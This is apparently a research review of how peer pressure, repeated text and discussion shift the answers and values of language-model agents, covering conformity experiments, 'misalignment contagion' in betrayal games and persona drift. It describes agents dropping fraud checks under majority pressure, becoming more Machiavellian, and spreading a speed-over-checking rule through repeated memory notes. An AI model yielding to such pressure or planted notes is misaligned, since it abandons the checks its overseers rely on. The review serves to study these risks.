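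In the refund shop, four agents that still check claims could bring back one that has stopped, even without giving reasons, simply because they are the majority. But if four have stopped and the fifth has noticed that fraudulent claims are getting through, the majority would silence the only agent with a reason worth hearing. Dependable correction therefore requires agents that can tell these cases apart.

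### From Asch's lines to scripted peers

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth. Several confederates posing as participants answered first and usually gave the same wrong answer. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), people went along with the wrong answer about 32 percent of the time, but only 5.5 percent of the time if one other person gave the right answer. Psychologists later distinguished informational influence, where people treat others' answers as evidence, from normative influence, where they go along to be accepted.

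Researchers now run similar experiments on language models, with scripted messages in place of the confederates. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested 11 models on BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. The agent under study answers after six scripted peers, except in a baseline condition where it answers alone. The last column below covers the questions the agent answered correctly alone and gives the share it got wrong when it answered after the peers, averaged over five models.

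| Protocol | Peers in earlier rounds | Peers in the final round | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guidance | No earlier rounds | Right | Not reported |
| Wrong guidance | No earlier rounds | Wrong | 23.5% |
| Trust | Right | Wrong | 31.3% |
| Doubt | Wrong | Right | 47.2% |

Weng and colleagues call all three percentages conformity rates, but the name doesn't fit the doubt protocol. In that protocol the peers are right in the final round, so an agent that gives a wrong answer is disagreeing with them, perhaps because it has come to distrust them.

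The paper's main figure on majority size comes from the doubt protocol. When the number of peers acting alike fell from six to three, the loss for Llama3-70B fell from 69.9 to 32.6 percent. Weng and colleagues attribute the drop to weaker peer pressure, and they found that larger majorities generally had more effect. But because of the protocol, the figure is better evidence that a uniformly bad record leads an agent to reject a group than that the agent responds to the number of peers.

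A lone dissenter did not reliably help either. With Qwen2-72B, the loss rose from 30.0 to 39.9 percent when one of the six peers disagreed with the others. The paper's text attributes this result to the trust protocol, but its results list 30.0 percent for the doubt protocol.

Soffer and colleagues found that peers' influence on a model depends on how the peers are labelled. They gave 12 open-weight models the unanimous wrong answer of seven peers. Without labels, the models adopted it 13.3 percent of the time. This rose to 16.7 percent when the labels put the peers in the model's own group and fell to 7.6 percent when the labels put them in another. The groups could be humans and AI systems, different model families, or simply "Blue" and "Green".

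Adding a peer with the right answer made almost no difference if it belonged to the same group as the majority. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and that peer did not, the model adopted the wrong answer more often, 21.4 percent of the time. The group labels were colours, which carry no information about the answer, so the models were not simply weighing evidence. Asking them to reason step by step cut the rate of wrong answers without labels to 6.7 percent and removed most of the labels' effects.

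### Keeping right answers and accepting them

In the broadest test, *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had 23 open-weight models answer questions alone, then again after reading that several peers disagreed. When four peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models switched from a correct answer to the peers' answer on 22.8 percent of general multiple-choice questions, 54.8 percent of difficult science questions, and 71.0 percent of questions that required recalling a fact without a list of options.

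The number of peers mattered more than their stated reasons. On the general questions, agents gave up 11.2 percent of their correct answers when one peer gave a wrong answer, and 22.8 percent when four did. Adding a one-line reason to the four peers' answers raised the rate only to 24.9 percent, and having the peers profess certainty lowered it to 18.6 percent. But a one-line reason is a weak test of whether agents yield to argument, and these reasons supported wrong answers, so a discerning agent should have rejected them.

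Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, which an agent has little reason to defend. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that had survived a challenge from one wrong peer. On the general questions, four peers still overturned 14.7 percent of these answers.

In this experiment, one correct peer among the wrong ones cut the rate from 22.8 to 15.3 percent on general questions and from 71.0 to 54.9 percent on recall. An extra peer with a different wrong answer made little difference. The models therefore seem to have benefited more from seeing the right answer than from seeing their peers disagree.

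The rate at which models gave in ranged from 1.8 to 83.7 percent on the general questions. A model's accuracy partly predicted whether it gave in, but its size did not. Models also gave in much less on subjects they were good at, which suggests that an agent relies on its peers most when it can do little to check an answer itself.

An agent that never gives in would be useless as a colleague, because it would never accept a correction. Hussain and Nielbo therefore measure agents' receptivity to peers who are unanimously correct as well as their resistance to peers who are unanimously wrong.

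| Type of question | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| General multiple choice | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| Difficult science | 41.1% | 70.0% |
| Recall without options | 17.8% | 94.3% |

### When a group gains on balance

Whether these rates help an agent depends on how often its peers are right. Let p be the chance that the agent is right alone and q the chance that its unanimous peers are right, independently of the agent. Call resistance R and receptivity A, and assume that the agent keeps a right answer when its peers share it. It gains when it was wrong, its peers are right and it listens. It loses when it was right, its peers are wrong and it gives way. Its accuracy therefore changes by

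(1 − p)·q·A − p·(1 − q)·(1 − R)

If the peers are as accurate as the agent (q = p), the average gain in accuracy simplifies to p(1 − p)(R + A − 1), which is positive whenever R and A add up to more than one. For the general questions they add up to 1.345, so an agent that is right 70 percent of the time alone would be right 77.2 percent of the time with its peers. The sums for the other two types are 1.11 and 1.12. Even an agent that gives up most of its correct answers under pressure can gain, if it accepts corrections at a higher rate than it gives up correct answers.

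Prompts that make agents stand firm change both rates. The strongest earlier method that Hussain and Nielbo tested, called Reflection, asks the agent to reconsider before it commits. On general questions it raised resistance by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Putting these changes into the formula gives the following accuracies for an agent that is right 70 percent of the time alone:

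| Unanimous peers are right | No special prompt | With Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| 50% of the time | 70.2% | 70.6% |
| 30% of the time | 63.1% | 65.6% |

The prompt helps an agent among bad peers and hurts it somewhat among good ones. Copies of one model tend to be right and wrong on the same questions, so the prompt would help or hurt them less than these figures suggest.

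The other prompts had much the same trade-off between resistance and receptivity. Hussain and Nielbo tried to avoid it with a prompt instructing the agent to decide on the merits and to abandon its own answer only for a reason it could name, but receptivity fell by 10.7 points while resistance rose by 4.9. They argue that the agent has only its own answer and its peers' claims to go on, so a prompt can make it favour one over the other but can't help it identify which is right.

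Working through the problem can supply that missing information. On mathematics and physical sciences, asking models to reason step by step before answering raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On subjects that depend mostly on recall, it did not clearly change either. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after noticing the pattern, which weakens the result, although an independent rater who saw only their written criterion classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. The division also makes sense, because a calculation gives the agent evidence that does not depend on its peers.

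### Easier to mislead than to correct

Smaller models can fail the condition that R and A add up to more than one. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, gave four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 2,500 questions and the answers of six scripted peers. The models gave up 15.6 percent of their correct answers when three peers were right and three gave different wrong answers, and 62.9 percent when all six agreed on one wrong answer. Unanimously correct peers had less effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7 percent with mixed peers to 51.5 percent.

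Resistance was therefore 37.1 percent and receptivity 51.5 percent, which add up to 88.6 percent. By the formula above, peers as accurate as the agent would lower its accuracy from 70 to 67.6 percent. Individual models differed widely from the average. Qwen2.5-7B followed its peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong, while Gemma-2-9B rarely changed its answer.

The contrast in the paper's title is probably too strong. Qu and colleagues point out that the peers gave answers without reasons, which may be enough to make a model doubt a right answer but not to explain a hard problem to it. They also note that the questions a model gets wrong are likely to be harder to begin with. The comparison condition also makes correction look weaker than it is, because three of its six peers already gave the right answer, so making all six correct could add less. Hao and colleagues found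 the opposite imbalance in live debate among copies of GPT-4o, where wrong agents with a correct peer available changed to the right answer more often than correct agents changed to a wrong one.

Qu and colleagues also found that, among agents that began with a wrong answer, 56.8 percent switched to the wrong answer that all six peers shared, compared with 20.7 percent when the peers were mixed. These switches don't change an individual agent's accuracy, but they could hurt a vote, because a right answer with minority support can win only if the wrong answers are split.

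Agents also moved more often to an answer, right or wrong, when more of the peers supporting it had titles such as "team leader". One agent with such a title might therefore influence others as much as several agents without one.

### Reconsidering, counting and reading reasons

An agent that changes its answer after a discussion might have changed it anyway. Hao and colleagues had agents reconsider the same first answer under three conditions: alone, after seeing only their peers' answers, and after reading their peers' full reasoning. The five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed on 1,040 questions, which gave 5,200 agent-question pairs.

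In 2,436 of these pairs, the agent changed its answer after seeing its peers' bare answers. In more than half of those, it also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. Without that comparison, all 2,436 changes would have looked like peer influence. But among agents that kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 29.3 percent adopted a peer's answer after seeing what the others had chosen, which is harder to explain without peer influence.

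Those adoptions included 349 corrections, 295 new errors and 316 moves from one wrong answer to another. In a further 487 pairs, the agent resisted the bare answers but gave way after reading the reasoning, which produced 146 corrections and 166 new errors. The reasoning therefore did not reliably move these agents towards the truth, though these pairs may have been unusually hard because they exclude cases where the bare answers were enough to persuade the agent. Across all 5,200 pairs, adding the reasoning still raised individual accuracy from 44.5 to 45.9 percent.

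Hao and colleagues then tested what kind of text persuades. They selected 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed likely to give in, and had one peer defend a fixed wrong answer in each. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.8 percent of the time when the peer merely asserted it, 78.2 percent when the peer added reasoning-like text that didn't address the problem, and 87.0 percent when the peer gave a plausible but false argument. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the rates were 23.8, 11.8 and 37.2 percent, so that model adopted the wrong answer less often when the peer added irrelevant text than when it only asserted the answer.

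The false argument was more persuasive than the filler for all three models tested. This is some evidence that content persuades agents, though the arguments were also longer. It gives little reason to expect discussion to correct errors, because an agent that responds to arguments may still respond to bad ones. This weakness could matter more for values, since someone can make a plausible case for almost any trade-off between speed and care.

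### The same words with no speaker

Some apparent conformity may not require peers. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested six small open models. After a model answered a question, they inserted six lines stating a wrong answer, such as "The answer is B," sometimes attributed to speakers and sometimes not.

| Text inserted before the second answer | Correct answers lost |
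|---|---|
| A plain request to check again | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six lines with a wrong answer and no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same lines from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The same lines from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The lines were slightly less effective when they included anonymous people. Their effect persisted when the researchers reworded each line, but it nearly vanished when the lines named an option that did not exist, so the models were not just copying any letter they saw.

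A line that isn't presented as any agent's view cannot produce conformity in the strict sense, so experiments like BenchForm may count much of the models' ordinary response to text as social influence. Hu and Qu suggest that the models treat the lines as evidence. In a smaller test, models gave up 97.0 percent of their correct answers after seeing the lines alone, but 52.0 percent after seeing them with a short preface describing them as an unrelated random string.

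The number of speakers still had some effect. In tests on two models, one named speaker overturned 51.3 percent of correct answers and six overturned 62.7 percent. But a single line without a speaker overturned 91.6 percent, and repeating it six times lowered the rate to 74.7 percent, perhaps because the repetition began to look odd.

If deployed agents react in the same way, a minority preference could influence other agents as much as a majority one. Suppose agent B's note about putting speed before checking turns up in a memory file, a case summary and a handover log. Another agent may then find three statements of the rule, all from one source. Counting the agents that hold the view would not reveal this repetition, and a defence that only limits how many colleagues an agent can hear from would not stop it.

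These models had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and the wrong answer was normally the one each model already rated most likely after the right one. A randomly chosen wrong answer worked almost as well, at 60.7 percent. Larger models may be less easily led by bare text. Some models also seem to respond to social motives. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that separate conforming to be accurate from conforming to avoid conflict or gain acceptance. Up to five of six models showed both kinds of conformity, and their internal activity suggested that the two may work through different mechanisms.

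### Giving in without changing one's mind

A person who goes along with a group may still privately disagree. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for something comparable inside four open models, using questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to get from the building to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. Three scripted peers then say "Rome". Ni and Zou tested whether a model that also answers "Rome" still works out "Spain" internally.

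The researchers read the model's internal activity as it began its second answer. They used the Jacobian lens, which takes activity from the middle of the network and ranks the words the model is poised to say. They recorded how often the unstated step, here "Spain", appeared among the top 100 words and subtracted the rate for an unrelated name. A score of zero means the step appeared no more often than the unrelated name.

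Ni and Zou fixed the hypotheses, the layers to read and the types of question for each model before collecting its test data. This pre-registration matters because a network has many layers, and a researcher who chose among them afterwards could easily find a misleading pattern. The rule for choosing layers differed between models, but Ni and Zou recorded each change before the test it affected.

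| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Score when it gave in, visible | Score when it gave in, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

When the earlier answer was visible, three of the four models clearly still represented the original step while stating the majority's answer, and all four did when it was hidden. So the step can't simply have come from rereading the earlier answer, and the models were probably working it out again from the question.

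Hiding a model's earlier answer also changed how often it gave in. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8 percent of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89 percent when it couldn't. Two other models also gave in more often when the answer was hidden, but Llama gave in less often. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that the design of an agent's memory could matter as much as the number of peers. The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' list experiment never saw their own earlier opinions, which may have made them easier to sway.

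To test whether the retained step could still affect the answer, Ni and Zou strengthened the activity associated with it. This brought back the original answer in 41 percent of cases with Qwen3.5-4B and 19 percent with Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8 and 9 percent when they strengthened an unrelated name. Gemma returned to its original answer in at most 4 percent of cases, no more than with the unrelated name, and Llama never did. Strengthening the answer itself worked in all four models, so the method could change their answers. However, Ni and Zou picked the best strength for each model afterwards, and the result for Qwen3.6-27B is only marginally distinguishable from chance.

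The name "silent dissent" somewhat overstates the evidence, because a model can represent Spain without believing that the answer is Madrid. On average, the models that gave in also represented the intermediate step behind their peers' answer. A low score for the original step is also weak evidence that a model was persuaded. When a coordinator simply ordered the models to report a wrong answer, with no attempt to persuade them, the original step became nearly undetectable in three of them. In free debate, votes based on these internal readings were generally no more accurate than votes based on what the agents said.

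The findings support the modest conclusion that agents in a group can agree more in what they say than in their underlying computations. An agent that agrees only outwardly might return to its first answer as soon as its peers are gone. That would help in the refund shop, unless the agent had already written the majority's view in its memory file. The next session would then start from that note, and the agent could treat a concession it made under pressure as a standing instruction.

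### From facts to values

Nearly all of these experiments concern facts or puzzles with a right answer. They show how peers can change an agent's answer, but the results would apply to values only if several further assumptions held.

Peers would first need to have a similar influence on questions without a right answer, and there is fair evidence that they do. *Conformity in Large Language Models (2024)* reports that models followed larger unanimous groups more often on both subjective and objective questions. De Marzo and colleagues found that majorities also shifted political opinions.

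It is less clear whether agents would resist as well on values as on facts. Hussain and Nielbo's results suggest that models resist best when they can check an answer themselves. No calculation settles how much speed justifies a mistake, so agents might give up values as easily as they give up recalled facts. But developers train models to hold certain values, and a model may defend honesty more firmly than the date of a battle. *ValueFlow* found that peers' statements had little effect on GPT-4o's honesty score and a large effect on Qwen3-8B's. An agent can also check a proposal against its system prompt, which might help it resist as calculation does in arithmetic.

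The change would also have to last. Value drift takes place over a series of interactions, but most of these tests stop at the first answer after the peers have spoken. A single answer of "Rome" does not show that a model has acquired a lasting view about Italy, and an agent that once endorses skipping a check may still perform the check.

Resistance and receptivity, like correction, need a reference position when the subject is values. Researchers would have to choose that position in advance and then test whether agents accept arguments for it more readily than arguments against it.

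The most recent experiment comes closer to testing values in one respect, because its questions allow several good answers. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to fill in a missing word, for instance in a sentence about a plain-looking soup that was surprisingly good. They asked each question 100 times to see which words a model favoured. Then they gave the model a choice of words and told it that the other participants had all picked one it had chosen less often.

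All six models shifted toward the other participants' word. If the model sometimes produced that word by itself, ten participants raised its share by an average of 49 percentage points, ranging from 33 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the model had never produced the word, its share rose by 30 points when it was close in meaning to the model's favourite and did not rise when it was far in meaning. Ten participants had little more effect than five.

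Choosing an adjective for soup is very different from making a moral judgement, and each trial was a new conversation, so the model could not see any earlier choice. But if values follow the same pattern, ten colleagues would not get a careful agent to abandon checking altogether, though they might get it to accept a slightly quicker check, and later an even quicker one. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a series of small, plausible steps could lead a model to conform where one large step would fail, but they did not test this.

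## Whether ordinary conversation shifts values

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted a message or scripted the peers. Agents at work mostly plan, argue and bargain with one another, and their values might shift as they do, even if nobody has designed an idea to spread among them.

What counts as drift depends on where the agent started. Some agents have only a minimal system prompt, so their first answers are close to the model's own values. For others, the system prompt assigns a persona, an identity that may come with opinions the model does not share. An agent that stops expressing those opinions has drifted from its persona, but it may have moved closer to what the model would say without one.

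### Moral dilemmas in pairs and threes

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested agents that had no persona beyond a name. Six models judged dilemmas in which a person breaks a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people. In the solo condition, an agent wrote a private argument and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and rated the act in each round. The prompt included instructions to work towards a consensus and to adjust their opinion if the arguments warranted it. Each agent then gave a final rating in private.

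Groups were more willing than single agents to accept direct harm to one person to benefit many, such as pushing someone to their death to save five others. They showed no clear change on dilemmas with less direct harm, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several.

The researchers express the shift as a number β. For any point k on the scale,

odds of a rating above k in a group = e^β × odds of a rating above k alone

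For direct harm, β was 0.59, so discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. A model that rated an act above 4 in 20 percent of cases when alone would do so in about 31 percent after discussion. Groups of two and groups of three did not clearly differ.

The second column below gives β for each model. The other two columns give the same kind of estimate for a questionnaire that measures willingness to use harm as a means separately from equal concern for everyone, including strangers.

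| Model | Accepting harm in the dilemmas | Harm as a means | Equal concern for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.65 | 3.35 | No clear change |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.23 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 1.63 | −5.36 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.61 | −0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.68 | 1.43 | No clear change |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 (groups of three only) | 1.67 | −1.15 |

With Gemma's β, the 20 percent in the example would rise to 57 percent. GPT-4.1 had the smallest shift and was also the least accepting of direct harm when it answered alone.

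### Why the groups accepted more harm

Human groups show a similar shift. Psychologists have suggested that this happens because being with others reduces stress, or because people who feel connected are more willing to agree on a sacrifice. An experiment by Rokosz and colleagues separated three possible influences: the weight people give to consequences, the weight they give to moral rules, and their preference for doing nothing. Only the weight given to consequences rose in groups.

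Keshmirian and colleagues used the same kind of questionnaire and concluded that most models differ from people, with some becoming more impartial and others readier to break rules. The evidence for greater impartiality is poor. They reported that equal concern for everyone rose when they pooled the models, but in their results by model, it did not clearly rise in any of the six and fell in three. Willingness to use harm as a means rose in five, so the evidence for that change is better.

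The explanations for individual models are also hard to rely on. For scenarios where breaking a rule gives the best outcome, the paper interprets a positive coefficient for GPT-4.1 and a negative one for Llama in the same way, as a move towards maximising welfare. When the models were pooled, the only clear increase was for actions that had the best outcome and broke no rule. This is closer to the human pattern than the paper's conclusion suggests.

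The direction of the shift also depended on the kind of dilemma. In a separate set of dilemmas, where doing nothing causes the harm and brings the benefit, groups running on GPT-4.1 and Gemma became less accepting of that choice. It is therefore too broad to say that discussion made these models more utilitarian.

The paper's sample conversation shows how a rating can climb. In the scenario, an enemy doctor will kill both of a parent's children unless the parent hands one over. The first agent rates handing over a child at 2. The second answers with 3, the first moves to 4 and the second to 5, and by the end of the discussion both are at 6. One then gives a 7 in private. Neither agent lowers its rating at any point. Each praises the other's contribution and repeats most of it. Three times, the second agent suggests that a higher score might be right because the case is so complex, although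 complexity doesn't favor a higher score over a lower one.

One conversation cannot establish the cause, but it suggests that agreement itself pushed the ratings up. An agent that takes a small increase as a sign of insight and adds another can end up with a much higher rating without hearing a new argument. The emotional tone also changed. A classifier labelled 39 percent of solo arguments as mainly disgusted, compared with 19 percent of group arguments.

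The design leaves open whether the ratings would have risen without another agent. A solo agent answered once, while a group member went through six rounds of argument before its final rating. Hao and colleagues found that agents often change their answers when they reconsider alone. A solo agent that reviewed its own argument six times would have been a better comparison, and might have shown part of the same rise.

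### Games with promises and betrayals

Values can also change while agents work on another task. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) tested agents before and after games played for points. They call the spread of misaligned behaviour between interacting models "misalignment contagion".

Three agents played five rounds. In each round, every agent sent one short message and then chose separately for each opponent whether to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that cooperate gain 3 points each, but if one betrays a cooperator, it gains 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. In Chicken, an agent gains 7 by holding firm against one that gives way, but if both hold firm, neither gains anything. In Stag Hunt, two agents that hunt a stag together gain 4 each, an agent that hunts a stag alone gets nothing, and one that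 hunts a hare gets at least 2.

Before and after each game, the agent under study answered yes-or-no questions about 12 traits, such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Its score on each trait was the share of its answers that fit the trait. In some games, all three players had the same default prompt. In other games, one opponent had a prompt to value honesty and the well-being of others, and another had a prompt to win by any means and lie if necessary.

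The table shows the default agent's average change in percentage points. The last two columns cover games against the mixed opponents in which the software also inserted a reminder before each of the agent's turns.

| Model and trait | Default opponents | Mixed opponents | System prompt repeated | System prompt and traits repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, agreeableness | −17 | −32 | −46 | −6 |
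| Llama 3.3 70B, Machiavellianism | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, agreeableness | −9 | −15 | −29 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Machiavellianism | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, agreeableness | +4 | +3 | −9 | +7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Machiavellianism | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |
| gpt-oss-120b, agreeableness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Machiavellianism | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

Only Llama and DeepSeek became more antisocial after playing, though the paper's summary states this finding about models in general. Without reminders, gpt-oss barely changed on most traits and became somewhat more inclined to cooperate with other AI systems. Qwen's antisocial scores mostly fell.

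The drop in Llama's agreeableness against default opponents is weak evidence of contagion, because the game's rules could have changed the agent's answers before any opponent spoke. The agent took the first test after the system prompt but before the game, and had also read the rules by the second test. Under the rules, the highest score wins, and in some games the lowest scorer would be shut down.

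The comparison between default and mixed opponents is more convincing because the games were the same. For Llama, the four antisocial traits rose by about 25 points more when a malicious player took part, even though a benevolent one also played. For DeepSeek, the difference was about nine points. Still, an agent that has just been cheated may have good reason to say that people will exploit trust. The agents were tested with the game still in context, so the scores do not show whether they would carry their new attitude into other work.

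### Why repeating the instructions backfired

Reminding an agent of its system prompt, an obvious remedy, can increase the shift. When Chang and colleagues repeated the prompt before every turn, Llama and DeepSeek moved further in the antisocial direction. Qwen, which had become less Machiavellian without the reminder, became more Machiavellian with it.

Part of the researchers' explanation is that a prompt describes only some of a model's character. Llama's agreeableness came from its training, not its instructions, so repeating the instructions could not reinforce it. They also suggest that attention to the system prompt fades as a conversation gets longer, which would weaken the prompt's influence on the agent.

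A simpler explanation is that the default prompt begins "You are a competitive game player", and reading this before every turn may well make an agent more competitive. If attention to that sentence faded, the agent should have become less competitive, and repeating the sentence would undo the improvement. The conversations were also short, averaging under 2,000 tokens by the last turn. All three prompts in the study contained the sentence, so the result is weak evidence about repeating instructions in general. A shop that reminded its agents to check every refund, for example, might get quite different results.

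Chang and colleagues' own remedy, which they call steering with implicit traits, adds a statement of a trait the agent already had. Before the game, the software finds traits on which the agent scores above 85 percent. It then adds a matching sentence after each repetition of the system prompt, such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect." By their count, this did better than repeating the prompt alone in 33 of 40 comparisons, and it needs no access to the model's weights.

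The remedy worked well only when the software applied it constantly. When it added the sentences at about a quarter of the turns, Llama's Machiavellianism rose by 39 points, slightly more than without them. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because the sentences came from the same question sets as the trait tests. An agent that has just read several statements in favour of kindness may agree with similar statements without becoming any kinder in the game.

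Preserving an agent's values is also a different aim from improving them. With the trait sentences, Qwen's Machiavellianism fell by 19 points, more than twice as far as without any reminder. Chang and colleagues count such changes as successes because they are prosocial, but the remedy increased Qwen's drift from its starting point.

### Personas that never took hold

Atif and colleagues found very little value drift among agents with detailed personas. They built about 1,200 personas from answers to the World Values Survey. Each had a real respondent's background, such as age, country, work and religion, and a position on two scales, one running from traditional to secular and rational values and the other from concern with survival and security to self-expression. Agents from different cultures discussed topics such as irrigation limits and the retirement age, and each agent took part in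 about six conversations.

A judge model placed each agent on both dimensions twice, once based on its first two conversations and once based on its whole history. On the strict count, 1.9 percent of GPT-4o agents drifted between the two placements, compared with 3.9 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents and 6.4 percent of agents running Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model.

Yet the population ended up far from the one the researchers had assigned. Of the assigned personas, 10.3 percent combined traditional values with a concern for survival. By the end, the judge placed 18.4 percent of GPT-4o agents, 37.2 percent of Gemini agents and 39.2 percent of Gemma agents in that group. The share in the middle on both dimensions fell from 19.8 percent to between 6.6 and 13 percent.

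Both results can be true because they are measured from different starting points. Suppose the researchers assign 103 of a thousand Gemini agents to the traditional and survival group, and the judge finds 372 there at the end. If only 39 agents changed position after their second conversation, at least 333 must have been in that group by then. Nearly all of the distortion came early, so a measure that uses the first two conversations as its baseline misses it.

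The title *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* implies that the agents never adopted their personas. This is the most likely explanation, but an agent could also have given way to its partner within two conversations. The experiment cannot distinguish an agent that ignored its persona from one that abandoned it in the first exchange.

A smaller test supports the first explanation. When the researchers removed the background details and left only the value positions, the share of GPT-4o agents that expressed their assigned values rose from 44 to 71 percent. The details may have pulled the model towards the values it associates with, say, an elderly farmer. But the test covered only 82 personas, chosen to spread evenly over the combinations of values. Agents with middling values were the most likely to fail to express them, and an even spread includes fewer of these agents, so the selection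 may explain some of the improvement.

The study's setup also biases the drift figures downward. The agents read in their prompt that values are "deeply ingrained" and need time and repeated engagement to change. The judge gave both ratings after reading the history once, and the second rating also covered the two conversations used for the first. Agreement between the judge and human annotators was only moderate. The figures are good evidence against large, widespread drift in these discussions, but they could easily miss gradual change.

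Agents with a persuasive style had roughly three to five times the odds of not expressing their assigned values, depending on the model. Atif and colleagues suspect that an instruction to persuade competes with the persona by leading the model to produce whatever argument sounds best.

### Opponents in the same room

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) added a control group that Atif and colleagues lacked, made up of personas that talked to no one. Ten agents took positions on government subsidies for electric cars. Five had personas that strongly favoured the subsidies, such as a climate scientist who considers them a moral necessity, and five had personas that strongly opposed them, such as the head of a taxpayers' union.

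In each of 20 rounds, every agent read the others' statements, wrote its own and rated its agreement with six survey items from 1 to 7. Three items favoured subsidies and three opposed them. The software converted the ratings into a stance between −1 (against) and 1 (in favour). An agent that gives 6 to every favourable item and 3 to every opposing one scores 0.5, and one that gives every item the same rating scores 0. In the control runs, agents answered the same survey for 20 rounds and saw their own earlier answers, but did not read or write statements.

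| Model | Average movement alone | Average movement in discussion | Still on the assigned side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 100% |
| gemini-3.7-flash | 0.11 | 0.17 | 100% |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 97% |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 0.16 | 0.33 | 90% |
| claude-opus-5 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 60% |

Without discussion, every agent on every model stayed on its assigned side. With discussion, the two camps stayed well apart on gpt-4.1 and gemini-3.7-flash, and the favourable gpt-4.1 agents became more extreme, moving from an average of 0.67 to 0.91. The camps moved somewhat closer on claude-sonnet-5 and much closer on gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5. The researchers say that agents on the last two models abandoned their stances.

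That word is too strong for gpt-5.6-sol, since nine in ten of its agents kept their side and only became more moderate. It also needs care with claude-opus-5, because four in ten of its agents left their side but only two in ten crossed to the other. The other two in ten presumably ended at exactly zero, with no net position.

In another condition, the agents had less committed personas and each picked which peers to listen to. Agents on gpt-4.1 tended to pick peers who already agreed with them, and their opinions stayed further apart than when everyone heard everyone. Agents on gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5 showed no such preference, and their opinions converged whether they picked their peers or heard everyone.

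### Drift, persuasion or a return to the model's own view

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues define alignment drift as the loss of an assigned stance under discussion. Claude-opus-5 drifted most by that definition. But an agent might abandon an assigned opinion because its peers convinced it, because it conforms to the group, or because the persona never fully replaced the view the model already held.

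The less committed personas included a rural mechanic sceptical of electric cars and an enthusiastic early buyer, and the ten starting stances were evenly spaced from −0.8 to 0.8. The standard deviation of their opinions began at 0.47. With claude-opus-5, it fell to 0.16 in discussion and to 0.14 when the agents never heard from one another, so the convergence did not require peers. These agents seem to have returned to the model's own view as they repeatedly answered the same survey.

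The agents' behaviour in discussion nonetheless fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard formula for social influence in which each agent averages what it hears with its own starting opinion. The model fitted better than the alternatives in all five runs. A good fit to a model of influence therefore doesn't prove that the agents influenced each other, and the problem is visible only in the control runs.

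Results differed for agents with committed personas. On claude-opus-5, these agents moved 0.26 alone and 0.51 in discussion, so about half of the movement depended on the discussion. The proportion was similar for gpt-5.6-sol. Persuasion could explain that half, but the control also removed the agents' own statements, and writing a case for one's position may itself lead to concessions.

Even this part could be a return to the model's own view, if hearing objections only weakens the persona's influence. The experiment cannot distinguish this from movement toward the peers' average because its groups were balanced. With five agents on each side, that average is near the middle, and a cautious model's own view of car subsidies may be there too.

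A lopsided group could help distinguish peer influence from a return to the model's own view. Suppose a model scores 0.1 without a persona, an agent using that model with a persona starts at 0.6, and its peers average 0.9. If the agent's score then rises, its peers are influencing it, whereas if the score falls, the agent is probably returning to the model's own view. A further test could separate persuasion from conformity by having the peers offer good reasons in some runs and bare assertions in others.

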